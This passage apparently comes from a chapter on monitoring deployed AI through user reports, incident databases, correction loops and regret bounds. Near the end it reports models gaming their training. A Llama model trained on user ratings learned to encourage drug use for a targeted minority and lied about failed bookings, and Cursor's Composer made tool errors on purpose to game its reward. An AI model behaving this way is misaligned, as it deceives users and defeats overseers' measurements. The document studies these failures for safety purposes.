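A *rating*, usually a thumb up or down beneath a reply, takes one click and reveals only that the user liked or disliked something. A *flag* assigns a reply to a category of problem, such as offensive or dangerous content. In a *complaint*, the user describes in their own words what went wrong and often asks for a remedy. In an *appeal*, the user asks the company to reverse a decision, such as a closed account or a refused refund. Appeals show a company where its rules and filters are too strict, and they are easier to interpret than complaints because the company knows how many such decisions it made.

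Public incident databases collect cases from many companies. Volunteers send the AI Incident Database mostly news articles, and human editors decide what to include. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to pick cases out of the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database and 9,218 in the monitor. Part of the difference is duplication, because the OECD's software may treat articles about the same event as separate incidents if they were published more than four days apart. The AI Incident Database relies more heavily on a small group of contributors, with 123 named people sending 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

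Both databases depend on what journalists cover. Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, said the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Sudden, dramatic harm to a well-resourced English speaker is likely to be included. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, and the lender may replace the model before anyone describes the pattern.

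### From noticing a harm to filing a report

Users can report only the harms they notice. If a support assistant wrongly promises a refund, the customer finds out when the company refuses to pay. If it wrongly denies one, the customer may accept the answer, lose the money and never learn of the mistake. Complaints will therefore make the assistant look too generous, even if it errs equally often in both directions. Users may also welcome some harms, such as flattery, and rate them highly. OpenAI named a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one cause of the flattery in a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

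Users who want to report a harm must find somewhere to do so. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no feedback tool. Some others offered one on the web but not on mobile phones, or hid it in a menu. The forms always had categories for poor quality, such as inaccuracy, but only sometimes for harm, bias or offensive content.

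The researchers then had 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, assess 12 products against 11 usability criteria. They used the results to build a prototype and tested it in one-hour video interviews with 13 eBay users. Each participant imagined a problem with an AI feature, such as a biased or offensive reply, and showed how they would report it.

Participants readily used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons when a reply was unhelpful or irrelevant. When they thought the problem was more serious, or technical, some instead searched the menus for a way to report it or contact customer support, and some wanted to tell the chatbot itself. They were especially likely to skip the buttons if they thought clicking one only registered a vote and didn't expect a form to follow. Adding a flag beside the buttons confused some people, who couldn't tell how it differed from a thumbs-down.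 A label reading "Give feedback" made the purpose clear to many.

Thirteen people's reactions to invented problems cannot show how often this happens in real use, but they are a good reason not to treat the number of thumbs-down ratings as a measure of serious harm. A user with a serious problem may look elsewhere, find nothing and give up.

Users who do find the form may leave out details that staff need to investigate. Drug regulators have the same difficulty. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that reports contained 30% of the relevant information in the Canadian and American databases, 40% in the British one and 51% in the Danish one. If the user agrees, an AI company can avoid much of this loss by attaching the conversation to the report, but it still has to ask about anything that happened outside the conversation.

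### Triage and grouping

Staff then have to triage the reports, deciding which are justified and which are urgent. Suppose 1% of the support assistant's 5,000 wrong answers a day lead to a report, and one in 2,000 customers who received a correct answer complains anyway, perhaps because they dislike the policy. The company then gets about 550 reports a day, 50 of them about real errors. Checking a report costs a dollar, the same as grading a conversation, so checking them all costs $550 a day, or $11 for each wrong answer found. Grading random conversations by hand would cost about $200 for each wrong answer found, because only one conversation in 200 contains one.

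A single confirmed report lets the company compensate one customer, but to correct the assistant, staff usually need to see that many reports have the same cause. Suppose the 50 daily confirmed reports are spread evenly across 50 topics, one of which is gift cards. The company changes its gift card rules, and the assistant's wrong answers about them rise from 100 a day to 800. Confirmed reports about gift cards rise from about one a day to about eight. Chance alone would produce eight in a day on any of the 50 topics only about once in five years, so staff can be confident on the first day that something has changed.

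The overall error rate would rise only from 0.5% to 0.57%. With 10,000 graded conversations a day, the control chart from the previous section would take about a month to show this. Sorting the graded errors by topic would reveal the change as quickly as grouping user reports, but the company would have to keep grading 10,000 conversations a day. Grouping reports also requires staff to check them first. If staff counted all 550, gift card reports would rise from about 11 to about 18, and on most days some topic would reach 18 by chance.

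Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose making this kind of grouping the purpose of a reporting system. Their design, first published in 2025, has three parts:

- People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it.
- An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves.
- The administrator decides which patterns will lead to action, and acts when they appear.

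The administrator may be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. A developer can fix the system directly but may ignore the results. An outside body can apply legal or public pressure but knows little beyond what the reports contain.

Dai and colleagues compare two American systems to show why the second and third parts matter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. This may help the individual customer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in the complaints, although academics have found troubling ones. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of possible side effects, and officials look for reactions that appear unusually often after a particular vaccine and investigate any they find.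 Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system for AI in mainstream use that meets their definition.

### Measured under-reporting in medicine

The 1% in the example is an assumption. Dai and colleagues list who reports problems with AI systems, and why, as an open research question. Measured figures exist for drug safety and hospital care, but they are evidence about AI only by analogy.

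*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries, compared the reactions that researchers found by intensive data collection with those that reached official reporting systems. The median unreported share was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. In five studies of general practice, serious reactions were less likely to go unreported, with a median of 80% compared with 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%.

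Even severe harms can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes over six years were reported to the national monitoring programme. Reporting rates can be far higher where local arrangements are good. An Australian hospital cited in the same paper reported 71.6% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

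Hospitals also miss many harms on their own wards. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified harm among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Inspectors later asked hospitals whether their own systems had recorded these events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered for 266 events. The hospitals had not recorded 49% of these events, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether they had recorded another 16%.

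Hospital staff most often missed harm events because they did not consider them harm. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* gives this reason for 46% of the missed events, which staff regarded as known complications or side effects. Several hospitals required reports only for serious injury or death. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* notes that hospitals investigated few of the events they did record and made improvements after even fewer. An earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that hospitals captured only 14% of harm events. It counted incident reports alone, while the later study included other kinds of surveillance, so the two figures don't show that reporting improved.

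Reporting rates can be high. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife in the United States are reported to the aviation authority. At least ten other reporting systems supplement the main one, and air traffic staff alone contribute 7% of the reports. A bird strike is also easier to notice and define than an AI system's misleading answer about a refund.

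In most of these cases, a professional was reporting somebody else's injury. A chatbot user has a personal interest in complaining and can do it with a click, but may have no expertise and only four dollars at stake. The share of errors that users report could therefore be higher or lower than in medicine. If the support company used the middle range from the drug studies and assumed that between 2% and 18% of errors lead to a report, it would estimate from 50 reports that the assistant gives between about 280 and 2,500 wrong answers a day, when the true number in the example is 5,000.

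The company can better estimate its reporting share by applying the drug studies' method to its own customers. If it grades 10,000 random conversations a day for 30 days, it will find about 1,500 wrong answers. It can then check how many of the customers who received them filed a report. If 15 did, the reporting share is 1%, give or take half a percentage point.

### Why report counts are not rates

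The number of justified reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm per use × share of harms reported

If a customer support assistant has 1,000,000 conversations a day, makes a mistake in 0.5% of them, and customers report 1% of those mistakes, the company receives 50 complaints a day. If complaints double to 100, the assistant may be having twice as many conversations or making mistakes twice as often, or customers may be twice as likely to report them, perhaps because the company made the feedback button easier to find. Judging the product team by the number of complaints would therefore give it a reason to make the button harder to find.

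Random variation is a smaller problem. A daily count of 50 reports varies by chance about as much as a count of 50 wrong answers in a random sample of 10,000 conversations, so it would show a change in the error rate equally well if the other two quantities stayed constant.

Differences in how often groups report errors can also reverse a comparison between them. Suppose customers who write in Spanish get wrong answers twice as often as other customers but are only a quarter as likely to report them. They will file half as many reports per conversation, and the assistant will appear to serve them better. Staff who see only the reports will have no reason to suspect a mistake, but they can discover it by grading a random sample of conversations in each language.

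Mengesha and colleagues offer a method for separating exposure from harm when the data are poor. The analyst starts with a precise question that has four elements, abbreviated as SORT: the *subject* at risk, the *opportunity* for harm, the *risk event* to count and the *timeframe*. For the support assistant, the analyst might ask how many conversations with customers (subject) about company policy (opportunity) contain a wrong answer (risk event) each month (timeframe).

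The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods, using direct measurements if they exist, indirect ones if they don't, and expert judgement as a last resort. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per exposure, and the two trends together place the problem on one of four trajectories.

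| Trajectory | Harm per exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising | Continued monitoring |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling | Protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat | Keep the measures that work |

None of the labels describes how much harm there is. If the assistant's traffic doubled while its error rate fell from 0.5% to 0.4%, the problem would count as "mitigating" even though customers' losses would rise from $20,000 to $32,000 a day.

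### Counting chatbot replies about self-harm

The paper's main case is conversations in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It defines the risk event as a conversation in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, and compares 2024 with 2025.

The AI Incident Database contained two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms in total. Two of the 12 accounted for almost all of the increase in estimated harms. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on a survey of chatbot characters that appeared designed to promote harm. In the OECD's monitor, matching entries rose from eight to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

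The researchers couldn't estimate the trend from either database, so they used other figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had also reported how often successive models gave undesirable replies in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers estimated from these reports that the share of undesirable replies was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They combined these shares with estimates of the number of Americans using any chatbot.

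The researchers estimated that there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, of which 2.4 million and 4 million involved an undesirable reply. Total harm grew about 1.7-fold, but exposure tripled, so the share of conversations with an undesirable reply fell from about 60% to 33%. The researchers classify the problem as "mitigating". Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, they put the probability of that classification at 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

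The calculation clearly shows why exposure matters, but its conclusion depends heavily on one company's assessment. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of undesirable replies, so dividing harm by exposure cancels out the number of users and leaves only that share. The apparent improvement therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models on difficult conversations, which the researchers extend to ordinary conversations and to every other chatbot. They acknowledge that treating all platforms and ages alike may hide differences. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, who are drawn to character chatbots designed to agree with their users.

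### Harms nobody thought to measure

A defender of user reports can accept all these objections and reply that the reports are mainly for discovering problems, not measuring how common they are. Dai and colleagues argue that users' reports reveal problems the company has not thought of, because users know their own work, culture and circumstances. OpenAI did not identify the flattery problem in GPT-4o before release, but learned of it within days from examples users posted online.

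Vaccine reports show how much detail such a system can eventually provide. Individual doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the higher risk was mostly in younger men. Dai and colleagues think analysts could have confirmed this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start.

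Social media is an unreliable substitute for a reporting system. Flattery affected almost everyone and was easy to illustrate with a funny or alarming screenshot. Dai and colleagues contrast it with Reddit accounts of people who developed spiritual delusions during long exchanges with ChatGPT. Those accounts appeared at about the same time, but they read as individual tragedies and led to no comparable public response from OpenAI. Dai and colleagues concede that delusions are also harder to fix than a bad update.

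Researchers can compensate for some of this by analyzing posts in bulk. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava et al., 2026), a study conducted largely at Google, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model classified 575,000 of them as being about harms from AI, then grouped their topics into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without starting from an existing list.

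The largest category was general user frustration, which applied to 45% of the posts. But the results also included harms missing from the MIT AI Risk Repository, an established list by experts. One was grief at the loss of an AI companion, the subject of about 8,500 posts. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. Both peaks were visible within days. A company that graded only the accuracy and safety of replies would have missed this harm, because it came from losing the model and not from anything the model wrote.

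The model used to select posts probably missed more relevant ones than a check of its accuracy suggests. In a sample of 50 accepted and 50 rejected posts, 70% of the accepted posts were really about AI harms, and the model had found 97% of all the relevant posts. But in the full dataset, it rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted, so wrongly rejected posts would make up a larger share of the relevant ones. The check implies that one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. If that rate held for the roughly five million rejected posts, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found closer to 80% of the total.

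Reddit's users are younger, more often male, more often American and more highly educated than the general population. Over 70% of the selected posts describe harm to the writer, and society-wide problems such as the concentration of power were too rare to form a category. Rowe and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to decide what to investigate, and do not treat the posts as a measure of public concern.

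### Reports of severe failures

Over 1,000 days, the support company would receive about 50,000 justified reports of wrong answers and suffer, on average, one severe failure. Even if customers reported every harm, the first report of a severe failure would come after the loss.

Users could give earlier notice only if the failure had milder forms that they could see, such as a glimpse of another customer's address. Suppose this happened once a day and 1% of affected customers reported it. The company would receive one such report every 100 days, among some 55,000 others. Staff who sorted reports by how often each problem occurred would put it last. To catch such warnings, a reporting system has to send them to an investigator on the first report.

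## Feedback loops: turning observed harm into a better system

Once the support company finds a fault, through its graders or customers, it has to change the assistant and check whether the change worked. This cycle of observing harm, correcting the system and measuring again is a *feedback loop*. A loop moves the system towards whatever the operator measures, so if the operator measures what users like and users like a harmful behaviour, the loop will produce more of that behaviour.

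### Corrections by speed and reach

The quickest correction is usually a change to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. If the assistant misstates the new gift card rules, staff can add the correct rules to the prompt the same day. Rolling back the last update takes longer but undoes everything it changed. Staff can also block a feature, such as the assistant's ability to issue refunds. Developers can change the model itself by adding examples of good answers to its training data and retraining it.

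A new *reward signal* is the correction with the widest reach. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, so changing how replies are scored can alter them on every topic. The times below are rough assumptions for the support company, and a company built for rapid retraining can be much faster.

| Correction | Time to take effect | What it changes | What it can break |
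|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction change | Hours | Replies, while the instruction stays in place | Replies on unrelated topics |
| Rollback | About a day | Everything in the last update | Repairs that came with the same update |
| Blocked feature | About a day | One function | Service to customers who need it |
| New training data | Weeks | The model's habits | Skills that the new examples don't cover |
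| New reward signal | Weeks to months | Potentially all behaviour | Anything the signal favours by accident |

Developers look for such damage with *regression tests*, which rerun old questions with known good answers after every change. After adding an instruction about gift cards, the company should test the assistant on all other topics too. After a rollback, it should rerun the questions that triggered any faults the withdrawn update had fixed. If it blocks a feature, it can test whether the assistant passes the customer to a member of staff. A new reward signal is the hardest change to test, because developers have to look for effects that nobody intended.

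These tests easily miss small regressions. A change that spoils 1 in every 1,000 answers will spoil about two in a set of 2,000 test questions, and a model whose replies vary from run to run may produce two new failures by chance.

Anthropic had this difficulty in April 2026, when it instructed Claude Code, its programming assistant, to limit final replies to 100 words. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had found no regressions, but broader tests during a later investigation found a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. If one version passes 80% of programming tasks and the next passes 77%, developers need about 2,900 independent results for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

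Two other changes had made Claude Code worse that spring. Each affected different users at different times, so they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and its tests did not reproduce the problems. A company that releases one change at a time can find causes more easily, though it will release fixes more slowly.

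OpenAI applied four of the five corrections to a much less serious fault. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Nerdy's reward signal tended to score replies higher when they mentioned such creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was almost 80 times as frequent in Nerdy's replies as in other replies.

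The habit then spread to replies without the Nerdy personality. Developers reuse some of a model's replies as training examples, and researchers found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so developers added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. About four months had passed since OpenAI first measured the increase. A more harmful habit could have spread the same way.

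### The loss before a correction takes effect

The cost of a slow loop follows from a simple formula:

loss before correction = extra harm per day × (days to detect + days to fix)

Suppose an update to the support assistant causes 1,000 extra wrong answers a day, each costing the company $4. If the company finds the fault in one day and fixes it in three, it loses $16,000. But it has to grade all its traffic to find such a small change in one day. If it grades 10,000 conversations a day, detection takes about two weeks and the loss rises to about $68,000. In that case, faster repairs could save at most $12,000, while faster detection could save up to $52,000.

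A quick, partial correction also helps. If the company finds the fault in a day and an instruction change immediately halves the extra errors, the total loss falls from 16,000 to 10,000 dollars, even if the full repair still takes three days. But the formula leaves out any harm the correction causes. A hurried instruction that adds 300 wrong answers a day and goes unnoticed for a month costs 36,000 dollars, more than the original fault would have cost.

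A severe failure does all its damage before the feedback loop begins. Suppose each failure costs 20 million dollars, and an update makes failures ten times as likely, or once every 100 days on average. If the first failure is also the first sign of trouble, detection takes 100 days on average, at an expected loss of 200,000 dollars a day, for a total of 20 million dollars. If the update makes failures a hundred times as likely, detection takes ten days on average at an expected loss of 2 million dollars a day, and the total is the same. In both cases the company pays for one whole failure, and even an instant repair can prevent only later ones.

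### Why repeated correction works for small losses

The theoretical case for relying on correction comes from Christiano, who argues that retraining is enough when no single decision matters much. To add up the losses from mistakes made along the way, he values each decision as if all later decisions will be good. The total loss is then the sum of the losses from each decision, and if each loss is small, the total can stay tolerable even if the system makes many mistakes while it learns.

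Researchers in online learning, the theory of systems that learn while in use, have proved guarantees for sums of this kind. Suppose the company has ten versions of its assistant and does not know which is best. It starts by giving them equal weights. For each conversation, it picks a version with probability proportional to its weight. Afterward, it multiplies each version's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is the harm that version's answer would have caused and η sets how strongly the company reacts to a single error.

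*Regret* is the company's total loss minus the loss it would have had with the best single version throughout. If N is the number of versions, T the number of decisions and L the largest possible loss per decision, the expected regret has this upper limit:

regret ≤ (ln N) / η + T × L² × η / 8

*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this theorem from a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. The first term is large if the company reacts too weakly and keeps using bad versions, and the second is large if it overreacts to chance errors. Their sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T) / L, which gives:

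regret ≤ L × √((T/2) ln N)

*MetaCURL* (2024) gives the same limit for losses between 0 and 1, and multiplying by L extends it to larger ones.

With ten versions, a million conversations and a largest loss of 4 dollars, the limit is about 4,300 dollars, or less than half a cent per conversation. Each 4-dollar error lowers a version's weight by only about 0.4%, so no single mistake matters much. Over 100 million conversations, the limit rises only tenfold, to about 43,000 dollars. If the largest loss is 20 million dollars, the limit for a million conversations is about 21 billion dollars. That would allow more than 1,000 severe failures in a single day, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee against them.

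Even for small losses, the result assumes *full information*. After each conversation, the company must learn the loss each of the ten versions would have caused, including the nine it didn't use. It could replay every conversation with every version, but this would take about ten times the computing and a grader that makes no mistakes. The theorem also compares the company only with the best of its ten versions, so if all ten are bad, the company will end up with a bad assistant.

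The figure of 4,300 dollars also holds only if the company learns from each conversation before the next one starts. If results arrive overnight, each day counts as one decision, with a much larger possible loss. If no version errs in more than 5% of conversations, a day's loss can't exceed 200,000 dollars, and the limit over 1,000 days is about 6.8 million dollars. This is still a meaningful guarantee, since wrong answers at the usual rate cost 20 million dollars over the same period.

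In return, the company doesn't have to assume that customers' questions follow a stable pattern, because the limit holds for any sequence of losses. This supports Christiano's claim that a system can adapt to new circumstances. But the proof covers only a choice among finished versions, not the new version that developers create when they retrain a neural network.

The theorem also assumes that every mistake is recoverable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that nearly all guarantees of this type rest on that assumption, because the algorithms essentially try every behaviour and keep what works. Instead of adding up losses, they multiply the chances of getting through each decision without an irreparable loss. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each decision has a very low average loss, but only a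 37% chance of getting through a million decisions without a catastrophe.

In one mathematical model, a system can ask a mentor, such as a human supervisor, what to do. Researchers have proved that, without further assumptions about the mentor's rules, any system that doesn't ask constantly will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's rules are simple enough to learn, an algorithm can make both the total added risk and the share of decisions that need the mentor approach zero over time. The system acts alone only in situations similar to ones where the mentor has already shown it what to do.

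The support assistant could work this way when a request would change many customer records at once. But Plaut and colleagues have to assume that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, and two requests that look almost identical may differ in a detail that makes one of them dangerous. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, here the supervisor, so it doesn't help if the supervisor would have approved the harmful change.

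### The GPT-4o sycophancy case

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made this tendency much worse, partly because of the company's own feedback loop. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

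OpenAI had combined several small changes to ChatGPT that each looked beneficial when tested separately. The changes involved user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher training data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

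Before release, the update's results on standard test sets generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares their reactions with other users', and people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company therefore had to weigh favourable test results against a few people's impressions, and it decided to release the update.

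The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new problems. The episode lasted about five days, and the product had 500 million weekly users.

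This feedback loop was fast, but it failed earlier, because the A/B test relied on ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn good ratings. A model that flatters people will do well on such a test. A staged release based on the same metrics would have given the update to more and more users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on the OpenAI post of the same name, the software developer Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake to be letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the expert testers.

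OpenAI promised to let problems of personality, reliability or honesty block a release, even when they are hard to quantify and the A/B results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. A few days earlier, in a shorter statement called *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had admitted relying too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and give users more ways to personalise ChatGPT.

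### Sycophancy in 2026

Tests from 2026 still find a lot of sycophancy, though rates vary widely between models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Meta, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to attract unwarranted agreement. It counted only inappropriate agreement, so models weren't penalized for agreeing with correct claims. The rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The automatic grader matched the majority of human labels in 92% of cases, which makes a rate as low as 0.18% hard to interpret.

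They then placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message, as an assistant with a memory might do. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the increase over the baseline was smaller, at 2.4 to 3.5 points. The users were invented and the messages were written to invite inappropriate agreement, so these figures don't measure how often sycophancy occurs in real use. They suggest personalisation can make it worse and needs its own tests.

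Scores also depend on how researchers ask. *SycEval*, a test in which a user disputes the model's answer, varies the timing and the strength of the objection together, so a change in the score could come from either. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of that test, also cites evidence that models respond quite differently when a user phrases a claim as a question. An operator can use one fixed test to compare two versions of its system, but should be wary of comparing its score with a competitor's score on a different test.

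Researchers disagree about how much people's ratings cause sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people chose between two replies. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. In many comparisons, the two replies agreed with the user equally.

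Much of this preference for agreement was reasonable, because people favoured agreement with true claims. In the troubling cases, the preference depended on who was judging. When users made unsound moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. These results suggest that people don't always reward flattery. An operator can reduce the problem by choosing raters carefully and checking which kinds of agreement they reward, but it can't choose which users give thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback.

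Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared how accurate an assistant was with how much people liked it. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with instructions that stressed accuracy, two with instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and one with no added instructions. After a simulated user repeatedly disputed their answers to factual questions, the accurate version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default one with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%. On questions without this pressure, all four did about equally well.

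In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four assistants. They gave the accurate assistant the lowest satisfaction rating, 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default assistant. They rated the strongly sycophantic assistant about as highly as the default one, so an operator who relied on such ratings would have had no reason to reject it, even though it gave up almost every correct answer under pressure.

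This doesn't prove that people prefer false answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how readily it agreed. People may have disliked the way the accurate assistant disagreed with them. If so, developers might be able to make it more popular without making it less accurate.

Real ratings are consistent with this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their judgement. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The ratings measure only short-term approval, and some users may have changed their minds later, but training on thumbs ratings would still have rewarded those replies.

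### Training on approval

An older experiment shows how far this process can go. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, another model produced the users' ratings, and the researchers trained the first model to write more replies like the highly rated ones.

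Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned harmful ways to earn positive user feedback. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When it acted as a booking assistant and its booking tool failed, it claimed the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip. It also agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme.

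In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then reduced these susceptible users to 2% of those in the therapy conversations. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else normal advice. This earns the highest total reward, because the other 98% would have rated harmful advice poorly. Paid raters pose less of this risk, since a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply.

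Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings. Instead, the assistant learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the second model to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to flag the trained models, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models scored no worse than before training.

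The main weakness of these experiments is that they used simulated users. Williams and colleagues admit that one of their four settings, in which users who took harmful advice then had a good experience, was unrealistic. But they argue that most real users don't have to resemble the simulated ones, because a small minority who reward harmful advice is enough for the problem to arise. The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* make it more plausible that such users exist, but nobody has shown that a deployed model learned to single them out.

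Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for 20 harmless-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided correcting users' factual errors. After training a small model with each set of instructions, they found inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. They had chosen the 20 values because they expected this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects, so the experiment shows that the problem can arise but not how common it is.

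A minority can also suffer unnoticed in the support example. Suppose the company rewards the assistant for good ratings, and 2% of customers accept it when the assistant politely tells them they have no claim. If a tenth of those customers have a justified refund claim worth 4 dollars, the assistant can talk 2,000 people a day out of their refunds, costing them 8,000 dollars in total. These customers are content and don't complain. The average rating may even rise, because they no longer have to wait for a refund.

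### When the loop corrects harm and when it hides or feeds it

Fast training on user feedback can work well. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns each batch of interactions into reward signals, updates the model, runs regression tests and releases the new version if it passes. Cursor reports that in an A/B test, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

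Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. The developers at first discarded any example in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so it learned to make such errors on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. The developers then counted these errors as failures. Later, the model avoided risky edits by asking users questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. When monitoring showed that the share of replies with edits was falling, the developers changed the reward.

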